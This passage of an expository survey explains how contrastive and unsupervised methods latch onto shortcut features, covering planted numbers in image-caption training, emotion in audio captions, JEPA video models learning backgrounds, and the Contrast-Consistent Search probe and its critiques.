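| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

VSE++ learned almost nothing except the numbers. Fine-tuning CLIP for a few passes over the numbered pairs lowered its score, so the training suppressed features that CLIP already had.

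When only the pictures or only the captions carried numbers, CLIP's performance did not drop and VSE++'s dropped slightly at most, so the damage did not come simply from the digits hiding the pictures. As with planted signals in images, the damage grew with the number of distinct values, and using the same number for every pair did not harm CLIP.

Latent target decoding, one of the two remedies, adds a second task in which the output for a caption must contain enough information to reconstruct another network's summary of that caption. A number alone doesn't contain enough. The other remedy, implicit feature modification, is Robinson and colleagues' method of weakening whatever feature the network is using. It helped CLIP more than latent target decoding did but had no effect on VSE++, perhaps because CLIP had other features to use and VSE++ did not. Neither remedy restored the original scores.

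Bleeker and colleagues also argue that contrastive training on captions loses information even without a planted signal. If one caption of a picture is "a red car" and another is "a car on a street", an image encoder that keeps only what the first caption describes drops the street. They prove that the resulting features never contain everything the captions describe. The proof assumes that the encoder keeps only what the current caption requires, but the loss does not penalise extra information, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

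### Speech that names an emotion without teaching it

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* describes a case in which nobody planted the signal. The researcher attached an audio encoder to an image-text model and trained it contrastively on recordings paired with captions. Adding a large set of spoken words and read speech made the model much better at recognising keywords but worse at recognising the speaker's emotion.

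The researcher then tried to restore emotion with two further sets of recordings. One contained 7,442 clips of 91 actors speaking the same twelve sentences in six emotions. The other contained 29,428 clips from everyday collections, all with captions that name an emotion or a sound such as laughter. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The models in both later rows started from the model in the second row and trained for the same number of passes through their data.

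| Training | Keywords | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speech data | 13.3 | 34.8 |
| After the speech data | 89.4 | 21.1 |
| Then the actors' clips | 84.5 | 50.8 |
| Then the everyday clips | 92.9 | 21.0 |

The larger set had no effect on emotion, although every caption mentioned it. A caption such as "a man yelling and ducks in the background" shares both the yelling and the ducks with its recording. Few other clips in the collection have ducks, so the ducks are enough to match the pair. The actors, however, all say the same sentences, so the model has to use tone of voice to tell many of their clips apart.

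Grouping clips with similar captions into the same batch did not improve emotion accuracy (22.2%, against 23.1% with random batches), probably because captions of similar scenes still differ in small details. The researcher then replaced the captions of the everyday clips with 16 standard ones, such as "Speech with an angry tone, spoken by a person", and left the audio unchanged. Averaged over three runs, emotion accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.0%, while keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%.

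The paper attributes this gain to the many clips that now had identical captions. But the new captions also omit the scene, so it can no longer help match a recording to its caption. Colour distortion has much the same effect when it makes the colours of two crops disagree. The experiment made both changes at once. Adding a randomly chosen scene to each standard caption would separate their effects, because the captions would vary again but the scene would still be useless for matching.

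The emotion test also favours the actors' clips, because it too consists of actors speaking fixed sentences. On a test with improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%. The results in the table come from single training runs.

### A video predictor that learns the background

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder and a predictor together on video. The encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the predictor uses the current frame's list to predict the next frame's. The two views are the predicted and actual lists for the same frame. Anything that stays the same from one frame to the next is therefore very easy to predict.

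*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tests this with short videos of a dot moving in a square. The predictor also receives the dot's movement at each step, so it has enough information to work out the next position. The researchers added a background of random noise or small photographs, which changed with every frame in some videos. In others, it stayed fixed throughout each video but differed from one video to the next.

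A fixed background lets the model reach the minimum loss without encoding the dot. The encoder copies the background's values and the predictor passes them on unchanged, so every prediction is exact. This solution minimises both losses used in the experiments. VICReg adds penalties to the prediction error when outputs vary too little between videos or duplicate one another. Random backgrounds vary and are independent of each other, so both penalties are zero. SimCLR's loss is also at its minimum, by Wang and Isola's theorem, because the pairs agree perfectly and the outputs spread evenly. The dot's position is just as predictable, but encoding it as well can't lower the loss any further.

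The experiments then tested whether a linear readout could recover the dot's position from the predicted outputs. Networks trained with either loss did well when the background changed with every frame but failed when it was fixed, even with each network tuned separately. A network trained to reconstruct the frames still worked with fixed backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

The researchers also tried videos with three dots and no background. One dot followed known movements, one moved unpredictably and one stayed still. The table gives the average error in locating each dot, as a fraction of the square's side length.

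| Training | Dot with known movements | Unpredictable dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with SimCLR's loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Reconstructing frames | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Predicting the movement from two frames | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

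Both JEPA versions located the stationary dot well. On the dot with known movements, the version with SimCLR's loss had only a slightly smaller error than an untrained network, and the version with VICReg's loss had a larger error than the untrained network. A network trained to predict the movement located the moving dot well but the stationary dot poorly, because the stationary dot gives no information about how the other dot moved. No method could follow the unpredictable dot closely, because the readout had access only to the first frame.

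The researchers suggest using the difference between successive frames as input, which would erase a fixed background, along with any useful information in it. They also suggest adding a penalty for outputs that stay constant over time. They did not test either remedy, and they acknowledge that larger networks and real videos may behave differently. They guess that a network trained on dashboard footage might learn the clouds and not the traffic.

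Predictability is not the only influence on which features a model learns. Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, points out that a traffic light can be hard to predict and still help to predict whether the cars will stop. In his controlled experiments, unpredictable features could become better represented when they helped to predict others. In the dot videos, a model can still represent a fixed background instead of the dot, because neither helps to predict the other.

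### Contrast-Consistent Search

A language model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, even if it has information that contradicts them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read that information directly from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses no labels in training and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

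For each yes-or-no question, the program writes two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through the model and records the activations. A probe, which is a small classifier, then turns each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the statement is true. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, so training it amounts to finding a direction among them. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the one for the "No" statement, the loss for one question is

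$$\mathcal{L} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so it is an agreement objective in which one view's output has to match one minus the other's. The second term penalises giving 0.5 to everything, much as negatives in SimCLR penalise a constant output. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.25, and with 1 and 0 it is zero.

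The two statements in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. Suppose one activation is 1 whenever a statement ends in "Yes" and −1 whenever it ends in "No". A probe that uses only this activation can bring the loss almost to zero by answering yes to every question. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average over all "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". The activation in the example becomes 1 − 1 = 0 for "Yes" statements and −1 − (−1) = 0 for "No" statements, so it no longer distinguishes the two groups.

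This step preserves information about truth if yes and no answers are balanced. Suppose another activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If half the answers are yes, it averages 0 in both groups, so subtracting the average changes nothing. If nine in ten answers are yes, it averages 0.8 among the "Yes" statements, so a true one drops from 1 to 0.2. If all the answers are yes, subtraction removes the information about truth along with the wording. Burns and colleagues balanced their data sets, which requires labels.

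The subtraction removes the easiest signal in the wording, much as colour distortion does with the palette, so the search must look for other signals in the network. But colour distortion varies at random, whereas the subtraction removes only a shift that is the same for every question, so any signal that changes from question to question remains.

On ten data sets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results suggested that CCS had found something like truth, though the data sets had no strong competing signal.

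### A planted word and a character's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss can't single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss using any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. It gives h to the "Yes" statement and 1 − h to the "No" statement, so the probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always 0. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such properties, and truth is only one of them. A second theorem shows that, if the loss treats the two ends of the scale alike, then for any trained probe and any other set of answers, some probe with exactly the same loss gives those answers.

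The theorems concern probes that can compute anything, whereas CCS uses a weighted sum, which can't express most of these properties. Like Robinson and colleagues' theorem about images, the theorems don't establish which solution training finds. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by training the probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

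They ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Two other unsupervised methods, one sorting the activations by their direction of greatest variation and the other grouping them into two clusters, then separated the prompts by word and did no better than chance on the reviews. CCS gave mixed results, and many of its 50 runs separated the prompts perfectly by word. Subtracting averages did not remove the words' effect because each word appeared in only half the prompts. The statement ending still affected the activations differently depending on the word.

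A more realistic version added a character, Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative" at random. The methods then detected Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might simply detect whether the last word of the statement repeats Alice's word. They had to make Alice repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear result with a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

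In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text. According to the prompt, she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the wrong answers Alice would give on texts about companies and answered correctly on other topics. The other methods mostly still gave the right answers.

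A classifier trained with labels did well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. CCS searches the features of a finished model, and it failed because it picked the wrong one. In SimCLR, by contrast, a network that relies on colour may never learn shape at all.

### Replies and newer methods

Several researchers had found related problems. Farquhar and colleagues report that Emmons (2023) had already noticed that the loss matters little. Subtracting the averages and then taking the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired statements does 97–98% as well as CCS. Roger (2023) built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found cases where CCS learned features unrelated to truth.

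Burns suggested in 2022 that few features would look like truth, so someone could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because a model that predicts internet text has use for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. They expect stricter consistency conditions to remove planted words but not these beliefs.

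To repair the subtraction step, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping the statement pairs by their activations and subtracting averages within each group. If "Banana" and "Shed" prompts fall into separate groups, each word has the same effect throughout its group, so the subtraction removes that effect. The repair would fail if the groups matched the answers, because it would also remove the information about truth.

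Newer work replaces the probe with the model's own predictions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that predict one another. The model estimates the probability of each example's label from all the other labelled examples. The method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without the penalty, giving every example the same label would score very well.

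The method's labels worked as well as correct labels on questions about common misconceptions and on checking solutions to mathematics problems. They did better than labels from human annotators on judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The method was 80% accurate at guessing the sex of a blog's author, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it matched one trained on human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

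They also designed a task to make the method fail. They preferred any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has no bearing on which poems the model rates as better. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory consistent with this result, in which such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data. The paper therefore counts the whole procedure, including pretraining, as partly supervised.

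The opposite case, in which a concept is present but another is more prominent, is closer to the colour shortcut. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, tests CCS and several other methods in this case. The researchers paired correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, then randomly chose one of each pair to receive extra punctuation, a change of tense or a character's approval. Performance fell most with the most prominent changes. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked for factual accuracy, and sorted online comments by toxicity even when the prompt asked about something else.

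Two further challenges were unbalanced data and questions with no definite answer, such as political opinions. No method performed reliably on any of the three challenges. Combining several probes, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues tested a substitute for Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less computation, citing evidence that its labels are about as accurate. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about Internal Coherence Maximization.

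### Finding the wrong signal without labels

Chen and colleagues could use ImageNet's labels to see that crops alone gave poor features, and they could plot the colour histograms. But CCS is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, and nobody can recognise a character's opinion by looking at a list of activations.

Labels are hard to avoid, even in research on unlabelled methods. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means true, so Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the direction with the higher test accuracy. They also sketch a way to choose it without labels, using statements joined by "and", which can be true only if both parts are. Canavan and colleagues also chose the direction by test accuracy, and chose which layer of the model to probe by its accuracy on the original mathematics problems.

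Planted signals can partly replace labels. Researchers who add a random word or an opinion to the text know what a probe would output if it followed that signal, so they can test for this without knowing any true answers. But passing the test shows only that the method resists that particular signal.

Another substitute is to train on easier questions with known answers. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on product reviews, and it averaged 71.8% accuracy across all their data sets, about the same as when they trained it on each one separately. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers and found that it did not reliably work on harder questions. An easy set may also lack whatever misleads the probe on the hard one.

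Comparing CCS probes trained from different starting values requires no labels. When Alice's opinion was only implied, the probes gave conflicting answers about companies, which would have warned even someone who didn't know the topics. But when Alice stated her opinion, the probes agreed with each other and were wrong about the reviews.

If researchers suspect a particular signal, they can vary it as SimCLR varies colour. They could ask the model each question twice, with Alice taking opposite sides, and penalise a probe whose answer changes. This requires knowing that Alice's opinion matters. Farquhar and colleagues worry more broadly about beliefs that a model represents even when the prompt doesn't mention them, in which case researchers have no sentence to change.
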